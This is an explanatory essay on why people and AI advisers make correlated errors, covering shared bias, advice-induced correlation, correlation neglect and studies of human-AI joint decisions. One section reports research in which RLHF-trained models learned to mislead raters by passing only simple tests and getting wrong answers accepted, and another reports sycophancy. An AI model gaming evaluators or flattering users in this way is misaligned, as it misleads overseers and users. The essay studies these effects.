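# Designing AI advice to decorrelate from human errors

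## Why people and AI advisers make the same mistakes

An AI adviser is an AI system whose answer or argument a person sees before making a final decision. Doctors consult such systems about scans, and forecasters consult them about probabilities. A common reason to use both a person and a model is that each can catch the other's mistakes. This works only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and they often make the same ones.

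If a person gets 70 of 100 cases right and a model gets 80 of the same cases right, the best score they could reach together depends on how much their errors overlap. If their errors are independent, so that an error by one makes an error by the other no more or less likely, both are wrong on 6 cases. The person is then right on 14 of the 20 cases the model gets wrong, and someone who always picked the better answer would score 94. If the errors overlap as much as possible, the person is wrong on all 20 of those cases, and always picking the better answer would score 80, the same as the model alone. Error correlation is the degree to which a person and a model are wrong on the same cases, or wrong in the same direction.

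### Error, bias and joint decisions

An error here is a departure from the normative answer, which is set by a standard other than opinion, such as a recorded outcome, a proof or a rule of probability. Some error is random noise. A radiologist who reads the same scan twice may give slightly different estimates of a tumour's size, and averaging several readings reduces this noise because the high ones offset the low ones. Bias is error that is consistently in one direction. When a person and a model are biased in the same direction, they have a shared bias, which averaging cannot remove. If a forecaster and a model both overestimate demand by 10%, their average is also 10% too high, and adding more forecasters with the same bias would not reduce the error.

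A joint decision depends on both a person's judgement and a model's, whoever makes the final choice. It achieves complementarity when it is more accurate than the person alone and the model alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out two limitations of this standard. Nobody can compute it without knowing the right answers, so it can't guide a decision as it is being made. A joint decision that meets the standard can also still be inaccurate, since it only has to be better than an unskilled person and a poor model are separately. They distinguish complementarity from reliance in the narrow sense, where the final answer must be either the person's or the model's. A joint decision can also be an answer that neither began with, such as an average. Errors of reliance are either overreliance (accepting wrong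 advice) or underreliance (rejecting correct advice).

### Errors in common before any advice

Prior error correlation is the correlation between a person's errors and an AI adviser's errors before either has seen the other's answer. Part of it probably comes from the text language models are trained on. That text contains people's reasoning shortcuts, and *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, gives this as a reason to expect models to learn them.

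Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested at which stage of training the biases enter. They took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which differ in their pretraining (the long first phase of learning from text), and finetuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They then scored 32 biases with paired prompts. To test for anchoring, in which an answer seen beforehand pulls a judgement towards it, they asked how much to allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether the figure would be above 74%. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, and this was also true of versions of Llama-2 and Mistral. Later finetuning therefore does not easily remove the biases.

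The evidence does not show that human text passes human biases on to models intact. Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of this bias, where positive scores match the human pattern, the standard finetuned T5 scored +0.50 and the finetuned OLMo scored −0.32, though both were trained on human text. Both models are also small by present standards.

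Human labels pass people's mistakes to a model more directly. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) follows survey research in dividing labelling error into systematic and random parts, and looks for its causes in ambiguous items, annotators' consistent tendencies and individual lapses. A model that learns from many labels will average out much of the random error, but it can't average out the systematic error. If most labellers make the same mistake, that mistake is the human consensus (the answer that most human raters or labellers give), and it looks exactly like a correct answer in the training data.

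Training a model on human ratings removes the errors that people look for and leaves the ones they overlook. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to score well on the prediction. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how this training affects errors. Their raters tended to check a computer program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests available. Approval by human raters then rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On a reading-comprehension task, with a reward model that imitated human evaluations of answers and arguments, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The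 models were small (about 7 billion parameters) and the raters had three minutes per question or ten per program, so the size of the effect is specific to that setting, but other training on human ratings can also leave the errors that raters miss.

People and AI advisers also make the same mistakes when they rely on the same faulty evidence. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, the report will mislead both the doctor and the AI, however differently they reason. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model this mathematically, with the person and the AI drawing on a common pool of sources. They define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and show that it stays roughly constant as the AI improves if the pool it can reach stays fixed. A stronger AI with access to the same patient records is more accurate,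 but its evidence is no more independent of the doctor's.

Overlap does further harm when people fail to notice it. Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a test result raises it to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. An AI model reads the same result and also reports 80%. A doctor who treats this as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and is now 94% sure from one test. In the analysis by Amin and colleagues, a doctor who neglects correlation still gains from the AI when overlap is low. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the doctor's decisions worse than they would be without it, and at high overlap, having the AI assist the doctor is never the best arrangement. These results are derived rather than observed in trials, but the analysis starts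 from experiments in which people did neglect correlation. Language models make correlation neglect harder to avoid because, as *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (2025) notes, users do not control the sources behind an answer and can easily mistake repetition for new support.

Finally, some cases are hard for everyone, which correlates errors even when the person and the model share no bias and have had no contact. If 50 of the earlier 100 cases are easy, the person might miss 5 of those and the model none, while on the 50 hard cases the person misses 25 and the model 20. Even if their errors are independent within the hard half, both are wrong on 10 cases, compared with 6 if their errors were independent across all 100. Shared difficulty is less harmful than shared bias when there are several possible answers, because two parties who are both guessing will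 often guess differently, and their disagreement is a warning.

People and models do not always find the same problems hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that human and model errors clustered around different abilities on some datasets, and hardly overlapped on one of them, Hidden Agenda. Prior error correlation therefore has to be measured task by task.

### Errors that pass from one party to the other

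Advice-induced correlation is error correlation that arises because one party has seen the other's answer. It can grow while the person's score improves, which makes it easy to miss. In the independent version of the 100 cases, the model alone was right on 24 and the person alone was right on 14. If the person instead sees the model's answers first and gives way on half of each group, they gain 12 correct answers and lose 7. Their score rises from 70 to 75, but the number of cases that both get wrong rises from 6 to 13.

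Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found this kind of shift in 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. On questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong on its own, raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were 20.6% accurate, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. On questions that Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the answers than without them. The records do not show that raters were randomly assigned to the two conditions, so the comparison only suggests that the advice caused these differences.

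People adopt a model's answer for several reasons, including anchoring and automation bias (the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion more than on the same suggestion from a peer). Saving effort also matters, at least a little. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators correcting AI-generated labels showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work. Annotators who liked AI less left fewer wrong labels uncorrected. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference, which counts against the idea that overreliance is just carelessness that money would fix.

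Users can also pass their mistakes to a model. A model asked to confirm a guess will often do so, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found in one of Anthropic's preference datasets that human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. It is less clear how much of this tendency comes from the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes most of the evidence that training on human ratings strengthens sycophancy as observational. Whatever its cause, sycophancy harms joint decisions because a person who offers a wrong guess can get it back, better worded, and count it as a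 second opinion.

### What happens on average when people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which prompted much of the recent interest in these questions, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

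Results varied widely between tasks. Tasks in which people chose among set options showed a loss of 0.27. Tasks in which they created something open-ended showed a gain of 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Relative skill mattered more. The combination gained 0.46 over the better party when people were better than the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In the same experiment, people scored 81% at classifying photographs of birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the advice. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

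These losses don't measure shared error alone, because they also depend on how often people overrule correct advice. A person who copied every AI answer in the hotel task would have scored 73%. People scored 69%, so they must have overruled correct advice more often than they corrected wrong advice, which is underreliance. Shared error limits how many corrections can offset those bad overrulings. The meta-analysis did not collect the case-by-case data needed to separate the two effects.

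Later work has confirmed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI only, using AI agents to find papers and extract data. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Across the 171 effect sizes that allowed a comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone, the combination did worse by 0.35, and more capable models had not eliminated this shortfall. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this finding comes from exploratory analysis, and the team checked its pipeline on only 30 papers per stage.

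In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) proved that a person who does not know how good an AI is can still be sure of gaining from it if its errors are uncorrelated with their own, and that positive correlation limits when such a gain can be guaranteed. They found positive correlation in forecasting and social-science data. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a more hopeful case, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and models beat both people and models alone because the two made systematically different errors.

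### Where each method intervenes

Reducing prior error correlation does little if people then copy the adviser, and reducing advice-induced correlation cannot correct a case in which both the person and the adviser were wrong from the start. The easiest way to reduce prior error correlation is to prompt the model to reason differently from people or to look for what they miss. Changing the training target has a more fundamental effect on the model. Developers can train it on normative answers instead of human consensus, or on a team loss, which scores the final joint decision instead of the model's own answer and so rewards the model for being right where the person is wrong. Adding dissimilar models helps to the extent that their errors differ from one another's and from the person's, but it does not remove a bias that they all learned from the same text.

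One method changes the content of the advice by appointing a devil's advocate, a person or model assigned to argue against the current view, whether or not it holds the opposite view. Another changes the timing, so that the person commits to an answer before seeing the advice. The rule of combination removes the exchange of advice. The person and model judge separately, and a fixed formula, such as an average or a vote, produces the decision. This prevents advice from correlating their errors, but it does not remove errors they already shared.

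## What shared error costs a joint decision

The simplest joint decision is the average of two estimates. Suppose a forecaster and a model each estimate next month's demand for a product. Neither is biased, and both have the same average squared error, σ². Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is a quarter of the variance of that sum. The sum has variance σ² + σ² + 2ρσ², and the average therefore has variance

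σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

If each party's estimate of demand is typically off by 10 units, σ² is 100. Averaging the two estimates reduces the squared error to 50 when the errors are uncorrelated, to 75 when the correlation is 0.5 and to 95 when it is 0.9. The typical error falls from 10 units to 7.1, 8.7 and 9.7 respectively, so the second opinion barely reduces the error when the correlation is 0.9.

Negative correlation is better than independence. At −0.5, the squared error of the average is only 25, because when one estimate is too high the other is usually too low. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) showed that, for crowds of any size, the gain over individual members is greatest when their judgements are as negatively correlated as possible. The paper compares this to hedging, where an investor adds an asset that does well when the others do badly.

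The correlation between the judges' random errors does not affect the error that comes from bias. In the general formula that Davis-Stober and colleagues derived for a weighted average, the squared bias of the average is a separate term. If the forecaster and the model are both biased 5 units too high, this adds 25 to the mean squared error of their average.

| Error correlation | Squared error of the average, no bias | Squared error of the average, both 5 too high |
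|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 120 |
| One judge alone | 100 | 125 |

If one judge were 5 too high and the other 5 too low, the biases would cancel.

A crowd whose members share a bias can be more accurate than its typical member and still be badly wrong. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which the experimenters gave people information that biased their predictions of sports results. The crowd was more accurate than a typical member in every condition, but it was not particularly accurate. A person and a model may therefore share a bias even if they do better together than apart.

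### Paying for independence with accuracy

Making a model worse is an easy way to make its errors less like a person's. Suppose the model's errors in the demand example have a correlation of 0.5 with the forecaster's, so that the average of their forecasts has a squared error of 75. A developer then changes the model, which lowers the correlation to 0 but raises the model's own squared error from 100 to 400. The average now has a squared error of (100 + 400)/4 = 125, which is higher than the forecaster's own 100.

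Part of this loss comes from giving a poor model equal weight. The best weights here, four fifths on the forecaster and one fifth on the model, bring the squared error down to 80, which is better than the forecaster alone but still worse than the 75 they had before the change. Removing the correlation of 0.5 reduces the joint error only if the model's squared error less than doubles under equal weights, or less than triples under the best weights. Evaluating a method that decorrelates a model therefore requires measuring both the fall in correlation and the loss of accuracy. Whether the method helps also depends on whether people adjust how much they rely on the model.

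Lower correlation is not always an improvement, even when it involves no trade-off. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how accurate a person and an image classifier can be when a statistical model combines their confidence. Raising the correlation lowers the combined accuracy only when the two are similar enough in skill. The demand example has the same turning point. If the model's typical error is twice the forecaster's, the model adds nothing at a correlation of 0.5. Above 0.5, the best formula gives the model a negative weight, because its estimate contains an exaggerated version of the forecaster's error, which the formula can subtract. A formula fitted to past cases could exploit this, but a person reading advice is unlikely to, so for an adviser it is safer to treat higher correlation as harmful.

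### Choosing between two answers

A doctor who must decide whether a bone is broken can't average "yes" and "no". If the doctor and the model agree, the joint decision will usually be their shared answer, so any gain has to come from the cases where they disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turned this into an exact condition that needs no assumption about how errors are distributed. Provided that the final decision never departs from an agreed answer, there is complementarity if and only if each party is right in most of the disagreements where the final decision sides with it.

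When one party is more accurate, shared errors make it harder for the joint decision to beat that party alone. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person gets 70 right and the model 80. With independent errors, both are wrong on 6, only the person is right on 14, and only the model is right on 24. If the person sees the model's answers and keeps their own on 10 of the 14 and 8 of the 24, the joint score is 82, which beats the model's 80.

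Now suppose both are wrong on 13 cases, with the same individual scores. Only the person is right on 7 cases, and only the model is right on 17. If the person keeps their own answer at the same rates as before, the joint score is about 79, so using the model alone would be better. The person is no less accurate than before and no worse at telling good advice from bad. But each additional shared error removes one case from each group, which is a proportionally larger loss for the smaller group, the one containing the model's mistakes that the person could have corrected.

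Campagner and colleagues applied their condition to seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's output and then made a final decision. In three studies, clinicians working with the AI outperformed either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

Their counts also show that a low error correlation isn't enough. In a study of knee scans, the implied correlation was only about 0.04, but clinicians overruled the AI wrongly 238 times and correctly 202 times. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. In a study of bowel lesions on video, the implied correlation was about 0.36, and clinician and AI were both wrong about twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Clinicians using the AI still reached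 80% accuracy, compared with 77% for clinicians alone and 73% for the AI alone. Some of the gain came from clinicians reconsidering cases where they and the AI had agreed. They corrected 245 diagnoses that both had got wrong, and got 173 wrong on review that both had got right. The comparison is imperfect because the AI was simulated in the knee study and real in the bowel study. Even so, independent errors only give people the chance to make corrections, and the clinicians in the knee study did not use that chance well.

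*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) states a theorem that a human-AI team can outperform both of its members only if the correlation between their errors is below a threshold. When the person and the model are equally accurate, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy. The theorem covers fixed rules that combine two answers and two confidence ratings, but not conversations in which the person and the model arrive at an answer that neither began with.

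Within that scope, the approximation holds only near 50% accuracy. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, the formula behind it gives a correlation threshold of 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The paper still uses a threshold of 0.8 for such judges.

The claim that no rule can help above the theorem's threshold is also doubtful. In Steyvers and colleagues' model, combining two equally accurate judges multiplies the strength of their signal by √(2/(1 + ρ)), which is the averaging formula in another form. The signal becomes 2.6% stronger at a correlation of 0.9, and there is some gain at every correlation below 1. The data that Guo and colleagues analysed also fit a gradual decline in gains as errors become more correlated. Among 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier, the average gain was 4.2 percentage points below their threshold and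 0.3 points above it, and the latter was not significantly different from zero.

### Using a model of unknown quality

The calculations so far assume that someone knows how accurate the model is and how its errors relate to the person's. People often don't know this, because models change every few months and people use them for tasks nobody has tested them on. Byun and Wilder asked when a person without this information can be certain that using the model will help.

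In their analysis, a person forecasts some quantity (the truth) and also sees a signal from a model. All three are measured as departures from their averages. The person can compare the model's signals with their own forecasts on as many cases as they like, since asking a model is cheap. Checking the signals against outcomes is slow or expensive, so the person can only put a lower limit on how closely the model follows the truth. The result uses covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities vary together (it is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations), and depends on three quantities:

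- δ is the model's minimum covariance with the truth, meaning the lowest value the person considers possible.
- γ is the worst-case error covariance, meaning the highest covariance between the person's errors and the model's that the person considers possible.
- The noise share is the fraction of the variance in the person's forecasts that would remain if the truth were held fixed.

Giving the model some positive weight is guaranteed to reduce the person's squared error if and only if

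γ < δ × noise share.

When the condition holds, the person can add a small multiple of the model's signal to their forecast to reduce the squared error by at least (δ × noise share − γ)² divided by the signal's variance.

Suppose the truth has a variance of 100 and the person's forecasts have a variance of 60. Byun and Wilder scale the forecasts to be the best available from the person's information alone, so they capture 60 of the 100 units of variance. The person's squared error is the remaining 40, and the noise share is 0.4. Suppose also that the model's signal has a variance of 80 and a covariance with the truth of at least 50. The limit on the error covariance is then 50 × 0.4 = 20. If the worst-case error covariance is 10, the squared error is guaranteed to fall by at least (20 − 10)²/80 = 1.25, from 40 to 38.75. With a worst-case covariance of 0, the guaranteed reduction is 5, and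 with one of 20 or more, no positive weight is safe.

Rearranging the condition shows that the model's signal must be certain to covary more with the truth than with the person's own forecast. In the example, when γ is 10, the signal's covariance is 40 with the person's forecast and at least 50 with the truth. When γ is 20, both figures are 50, so the person can't rule out that the model is merely repeating what they already think.

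Byun and Wilder show that a person who knows the full joint distribution of the truth, the forecast and the signal can use any information in the signal beyond their own to reduce the error. Suppose the signal's covariance with the forecast is 50 and its covariance with the truth is 70. A person who knows both figures can add a quarter of the signal to their forecast and reduce the squared error from 40 to 35. A person who knows only that the signal's covariance with the truth is at least 50 cannot be sure that adding any positive multiple of it will help, even though the model and its errors are the same. Past cases with known outcomes are therefore valuable because they let people use a model whose errors partly match their own.

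The condition is also easier to meet when the noise share is high, meaning the person is a poor forecaster. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule beat the person alone only when the person's signal was noisier than the model's. The person then increasingly depends on the model because their own judgement is weak, which Byun and Wilder describe as a move towards automation. The problem does not arise if the error covariance is certain to be zero or negative, and a version of this result holds without assuming normally distributed errors. But in Byun and Wilder's tests, prompting a model to think differently usually left the correlation positive.

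This standard is demanding because it requires a gain in every situation the person considers possible. Someone satisfied with a good chance of a gain could reasonably use a model that doesn't meet it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Byun and Wilder assume a person who combines information as well as possible, while Amin and colleagues study what happens when a person neglects correlation. They measure the quality of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The person starts with a prior (what anyone would believe before looking at the case), adds their own evidence, and then adds the model's. The precisions of these three sources are τ0, τH and τA, and their sum is T.

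A person who believes the sources are independent weights each in proportion to its precision. If they really were independent, the expected squared error would be 1/T. Overlap (λ), the share of the model's evidence that the person already has, makes the person's error and the model's error vary together, and this adds a covariance term just as correlation did in the averaging formula. The expected squared error becomes

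1/T + 2λτA/T².

Suppose an expert's evidence has precision 4, and the prior and a fairly weak model each have precision 1. Without the model, the expert's expected squared error is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.200. With the model, T is 6. The table compares an expert who ignores the overlap with one who allows for it perfectly.

| Overlap | Expert neglects the overlap | Expert allows for the overlap | Expert alone |
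|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.194 | 0.190 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.217 | 0.199 | 0.200 |

The expert who neglects overlap gains nothing from seeing the model's answer when overlap is 0.6. Above that, seeing the answer makes the decision worse, even though it contains some new information. The expert who allows for overlap is never worse off, but gains almost nothing at 0.9. At high overlap, teaching people to recognise shared evidence would remove the harm but would not make the model useful.

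The effect also depends on how precise the model is. Amin and colleagues define three regions: complementarity, where the assisted person does best; impairment, where the person does best without the model; and automation, where the model does best without the person. With the same expert and prior as before, an overlap of 0.5 produces no impairment. The assisted expert does best until the model's precision reaches about 6.2, after which the model does best alone. At an overlap of 0.7, the model impairs the expert when its precision is below 2, complements the expert between 2 and about 4.8, and does best alone above that. At 0.9, there is no complementarity, so the expert does best alone until the model's precision reaches 4, which equals the expert's, and the model does best alone after that.

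Automation in this analysis results from how people use the advice. An expert who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the model alone, because the expert could always adopt the model's answer.

When a better model draws more evidence from the same pool, its overlap with a human, meaning the fraction of its evidence that the human already knows, stays about the same. For example, a doctor might already know 600 of the 1,000 pieces of evidence within a model's reach. A model that uses 100 pieces chosen at random will share about 60 with the doctor, and one that uses 500 will share about 300, so the overlap is about 0.6 in both cases. According to Amin and colleagues, the overlap changes if the model gains a new kind of source, such as a sensor the doctor does not have, or if the doctor starts to look at different things. A developer could also reduce the overlap without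 adding sources by training the model to look for what doctors miss, because the model would then no longer choose its evidence at random.

### When distrust protects

People may discount an AI's advice as well as neglect its correlation with their own evidence. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, added trust to the analysis in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* and applied it to yes-or-no decisions. They assume that a person who neglects correlation multiplies the AI's evidence by a trust factor and adds the result to their own evidence. A factor of 1 gives the AI's evidence full weight, and a factor of 0.5 gives it half.

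Some distrust of a model can compensate for double counting. Suppose a person is right 76.0% of the time, a model is right 65.1% of the time, and their overlap is 0.9. Under the formula of Kong and colleagues, the person's accuracy falls to 75.1% if they give the model's evidence full weight, and to 75.8% if they give it half. Giving it full weight can lower accuracy at any overlap above 0.5, while giving it half weight can do so only above 0.75. Training people to trust a model more could therefore make their decisions worse when the model is weak and mostly repeats what they already know.

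Distrust makes joint decisions worse when the model is good. At an overlap of 0.5, the same person with full trust does better than the model alone until the model is about 81.6% accurate. With half trust, the person does better only until the model is about 80.0% accurate. No single level of trust is best for all models and tasks.

In this analysis, double counting does fairly little harm. For a person who gives the model's evidence full weight and no more, the formula implies a loss of at most about 1.5 percentage points, regardless of the person's skill or how much the evidence overlaps. When advice makes yes-or-no decisions much worse than that, a more likely explanation is that people are giving it too much weight, for example by copying it.

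Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw a response from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 of the workers. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

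That gain is relative to the workers alone, and neither pairing clearly outperformed its model alone. Workers with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers with Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone 78.7%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Double counting can't have been the main problem, because the estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. The overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data also ruled out complete correlation neglect, but could not show how much of the overlap workers noticed.

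Underreliance did more harm. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the models' evidence about a quarter of the weight a perfectly rational person would have. This probably overstates the workers' distrust, because the researchers measured the strength of a model's evidence by how often the model answered each question correctly over as many as 50 attempts. Workers saw a response without that record and could not know how reliable the model was on that question.

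In a simulation of better-calibrated trust, a rule settled disagreements between worker and model by choosing the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the model's record on the question. The rule raised accuracy with GPT-4o by 2.6 percentage points, to just below the score of GPT-4o alone, but lowered accuracy with Llama by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues attribute the drop to the workers' ability to read Llama's response and judge whether its reasoning made sense, which the rule could not do.

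Both models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. If people still gave a model so little weight, they would score further below a stronger model on questions like these. The ChatBench estimates cannot show whether current models also overlap so little with people.

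## How often people and current models are wrong together

To measure error correlation, researchers need cases with known answers that people and a model have judged separately. When each judgment is either right or wrong, they can start with the joint error rate, the share of cases that both get wrong. Suppose a person is wrong on 30% of cases, a model on 20%, and both on 15%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of cases. The excess joint error is the actual joint error rate minus the rate expected under independence, which is 9 percentage points here.

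The phi coefficient (φ) turns the excess into a correlation by dividing it by the standard deviations of the two sets of errors:

φ = (0.15 − 0.06) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.80) ≈ 0.49.

Phi is 0 when errors are independent. It can reach 1 only if both parties are wrong equally often, because otherwise the one with the higher error rate must make some errors alone. In this example, the joint error rate can't exceed the model's 20% error rate, so the highest possible phi is 0.76. The observed 0.49 is nearly two-thirds of that maximum.

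A low phi does not guarantee that people can correct many of a model's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of questions and small groups of raters on 49.9%. Phi works out to only about 0.29, yet the raters were right where the model was wrong on just 8.9% of questions. Even with independent errors, raters this inaccurate would have been right where the model was wrong on only about 16%. Phi also counts two different wrong answers as a shared error, although the disagreement could have prompted someone to check.

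### The trap in forecasting data

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the correlation between the person's and the model's signed errors (how far each estimate is above or below the truth). This works well for quantities like a tumour's size, which a good enough measurement would reveal, but it can mislead badly when the estimates are probabilities of future events.

Suppose two forecasters say 50% for every event, and their error is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both errors are −0.5 whenever the event happens and +0.5 whenever it doesn't, so their correlation is exactly 1. If the events are coin tosses, neither forecaster has made a mistake, and the correlation comes entirely from the randomness of the outcomes.

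Even when two forecasters' mistakes are unrelated, their errors can be highly correlated because both include the randomness of the outcome. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50%, and each forecaster independently misses that figure, typically by 10 percentage points. The outcome adds a variance of 0.25 to both errors, while each forecaster's own mistakes add only 0.01, so the correlation is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. Averaging the two forecasts would still halve the avoidable part of the squared error, from 0.01 to 0.005.

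*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used this definition of error on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, so the average correlation of 0.77 it found among three models partly reflects chance in how the questions resolved. The same is probably true of the 0.96 correlation Byun and Wilder found between human and model errors on forecasting questions. For the sizes of effects in survey experiments, they found a correlation of only 0.22.

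A better test compares each forecast with a good independent estimate of the probability, or averages the errors over many questions so that chance outcomes average out. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average, which is much better evidence of bias than the correlation. He also averaged the errors by topic. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models' topic averages correlated at 0.87 with those of human forecasters, and he concluded that the models had inherited human biases. But there were only five topics, and the human and model averages came from the same questions, so a run of unexpected outcomes would have shifted both in the same direction. On later questions the correlation was −0.28.

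### People and two models on the same questions

The largest set of case-by-case data on current models comes from Shi and colleagues, who collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters in the summer of 2026. The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets. Raters decided, among other things, whether an assistant was deceiving its user, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which claims about a culture were true. Three raters answered each question without help. The researchers took their most common answer as the human answer and compared it with the answers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

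The human groups were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the humans were right on 12.7% and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so both were wrong on 22.0%, compared with the 13.0% expected if their errors were independent. Someone who always chose the right source would have scored 78.0%. On the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, the correlation between errors (phi) was 0.41 between people and each model, and 0.60 between the two models. People were therefore a better source of corrections for Sonnet than Gemini was, despite being slightly less accurate.

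Based on the accuracy for each dataset, differences in difficulty between the datasets account for a little under a fifth of the excess joint error between people and Sonnet. The rest is overlap within datasets, which varies widely. Phi is about 0.56 for the robot tasks, 0.42 for cultural knowledge and 0.18 for guessing which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred.

The 78% ceiling should be discounted somewhat. When asked which reply the user preferred, the human groups scored 46% and Sonnet 53%, both close to chance. The ceiling on that dataset was still 70%, because one of two separate guesses is often right, but no one could know in advance which guess to pick. Shi and colleagues also left out datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, since people would have had little to add. People probably have less room to correct models on the easier questions that make up much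 of ordinary use.

Some of the differences between people and Sonnet were systematic. In one group of robot tasks, people were too cautious and Sonnet was too permissive. People correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe requests that people refused, and people correctly accepted 1 that Sonnet refused. Sonnet was more suspicious than people when judging whether a trading agent had lied about using inside information. It wrongly accused the agent in 31 cases that people judged correctly, and people made the reverse mistake in 2.

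### What happened when raters saw the models' work

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help for raters. In one, raters saw Sonnet's three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller parts, filled in those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The table covers all 3,957 questions. The phi values and the accuracies in the fourth column can be calculated from the study's other figures.

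| Help given | Human accuracy | Where the model was wrong | Where the model was right | Phi with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% | 0.39 |
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% | 0.62 |
| None, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% | 0.41 |
| Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% | 0.68 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but phi rose to at least the level found between the two models. The share of all questions on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

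Raters still tended to follow the model's mistakes when it offered several answers. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the reply preferences, even though they could not see the ranking. Gemini's subtasks left raters little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so most raters were reviewing a finished answer.

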